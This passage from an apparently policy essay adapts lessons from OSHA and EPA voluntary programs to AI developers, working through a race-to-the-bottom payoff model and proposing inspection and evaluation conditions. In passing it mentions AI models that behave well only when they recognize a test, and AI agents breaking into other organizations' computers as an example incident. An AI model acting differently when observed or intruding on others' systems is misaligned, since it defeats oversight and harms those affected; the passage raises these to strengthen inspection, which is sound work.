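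An agency should still be careful about what it infers from a company's openness. Coglianese and Nash found that Performance Track attracted outgoing plants, which were not necessarily the cleanest. Likewise, an AI company that enjoys publicity may be the first to volunteer. It would deserve credit for the information it provides, but its willingness to volunteer would be weak evidence that its models are safe.

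### When a reward can change a race

Companies that compete to build the best model may cut corners on safety because careful work takes longer. Han and colleagues' *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models this as a race between developers who either always follow safety precautions or never do. Those who skip precautions move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever behavior has been more successful.

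The result depends on how the risk compares with the gain in speed:

- If *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers choose safety without any help.
- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), the developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but most end up cutting corners.
- If *p* is less than 1 − 1/*s*, the developers do better as a group by cutting corners, and they do so.

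Incentives are most useful in the middle case. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. The two limits are then 33% and 78%, so a disaster risk of 50% falls in the middle range. Suppose also that winning at normal speed is worth 100. Two careful developers each have an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50. A developer that cuts corners against a careful rival is sure to win, and the faster win is worth 150. Because a disaster destroys that gain half the time, the developer can expect 75. If both cut corners, each can expect 37.5.

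| What the developer can expect | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | 75 | 37.5 |

Both developers would prefer 50 each to 37.5 each, but each does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. To change a developer's choice, a reward for being careful would have to be worth more than 25 if the rival is careful and more than 37.5 if the rival cuts corners. That is at least a quarter of the value of winning the race. The paperwork relief that EPA offered Performance Track members was worth less than $800 a year to each. A plaque or a listing on a website would have little effect in a race for a market worth billions, unless it helped a company win customers or recruit scarce researchers.

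Inspection could provide part of the incentive to be careful. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier paper that Han and colleagues build on, includes a chance that others find out a careless developer during the race. In the example, if that chance were more than one in three and a developer who was found out lost the prize, it could expect less than 50 by cutting corners against a careful rival. Being careful would then be the better choice even without a reward.

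Han and colleagues also found that sanctions can slow useful innovation when the risk is low, and that rewards can avoid this problem. But the model counts only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster would mainly harm other people, the model's third case can include a race that is good for the developers but terrible for everyone else. The model also assumes that someone can tell which developers are careful, and the history of the two programs shows how hard that is.

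### Conditions that the record supports

The conditions below are inferences from two programs for ordinary worksites. Nobody has tested them on AI developers.

**Outsiders should check every developer against its peers.** EPA never compared applicants with other plants, and some members had more compliance problems than their sector average. For AI, the same evaluators would run the same checks on all leading developers, including those that had not applied. Comparing developers can change the conclusions. According to 80,000 Hours, for example, Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. The agency would choose and pay the evaluators, since a company that hires its own auditor can also replace it. Evaluators would give the agency their full findings even if the public saw a redacted version. The reports about CAISSI matter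 because the agency also needs some distance from politicians who want good news.

**The agency should collect data on non-members before the program starts.** OSHA and EPA could not show that membership changed anything, partly because they lacked such data. Researchers did have it for 33/50. An AI agency could record how long each developer tests a model before release, how much computing power its safety teams get, and how well it resists an outsider's attempt to steal its model weights. If all the developers then joined, their own earlier figures would be the only baseline left. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they would have done without the commitment, but by then it would be too late to recover a baseline that nobody had recorded.

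**A serious incident should suspend membership automatically.** When OSHA left the decision to its regional managers, most sites where workers had died stayed in VPP. The agency would need to define a serious incident, such as the theft of model weights or an AI agent breaking into another organization's computers. Suspension would last until outsiders had finished investigating, and would not imply that the developer was at fault. An automatic rule gives companies a reason to hide incidents, so failing to report one on time should bring a longer suspension than the incident itself. OSHA's 2018 rules partly do this by making a site inactive if it reports late.

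**Members should still face random inspections.** OSHA learned of members' serious violations only through accidents, complaints and referrals, and Harrington's model also fails if nobody inspects the firms with good records. Inspectors of AI companies might examine a random sample of records of what each company's AI agents did in ordinary work. These records are harder to stage than a scheduled test, and models that behave well only when they recognize a test would be less able to mislead inspectors. Companies would object that the records contain trade secrets, as Anthropic did about METR's evidence. Letting inspectors read everything but publish little would address most of that objection.

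**Official praise should be no stronger than the evidence.** Officials at both agencies praised members as the best without showing that they were. A certificate for an AI developer could name the models examined, the tests and their date, and what the evaluators did not see. It would cover only what outsiders had checked and expire when the developer released a substantially different model. Companies in the older programs could advertise one good plant while another was in trouble. Similarly, an AI company could advertise a well-tested public model while using a stronger internal one that nobody outside had examined. METR's finding that Anthropic's unreleased models mattered to the company's rate of progress suggests that this risk is real.

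**The agency should plan an evaluation before it admits anyone.** Neither OSHA nor EPA commissioned one that could show its program's effect. With only about six developers, an ordinary statistical comparison would be unlikely to detect a real effect. If a program had no effect and each of six developers was equally likely to improve or get worse on some measure, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that all six improved. But at least five would improve about 11% of the time, so five improvements out of six would be weak evidence that the program worked.

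The agency could learn more from the same few companies by using random selection. It could hold a lottery to start half of them in the program a year before the rest, or randomly choose which of their models to inspect closely and later count the flaws found in each group. Inspecting 30 models would give it more to compare than certifying six companies, although models from the same company would probably share some flaws. The law or order creating the program could also end it on a set date unless the results justify continuing. Supporters would then have a reason to want the program evaluated, which VPP's supporters have never had.
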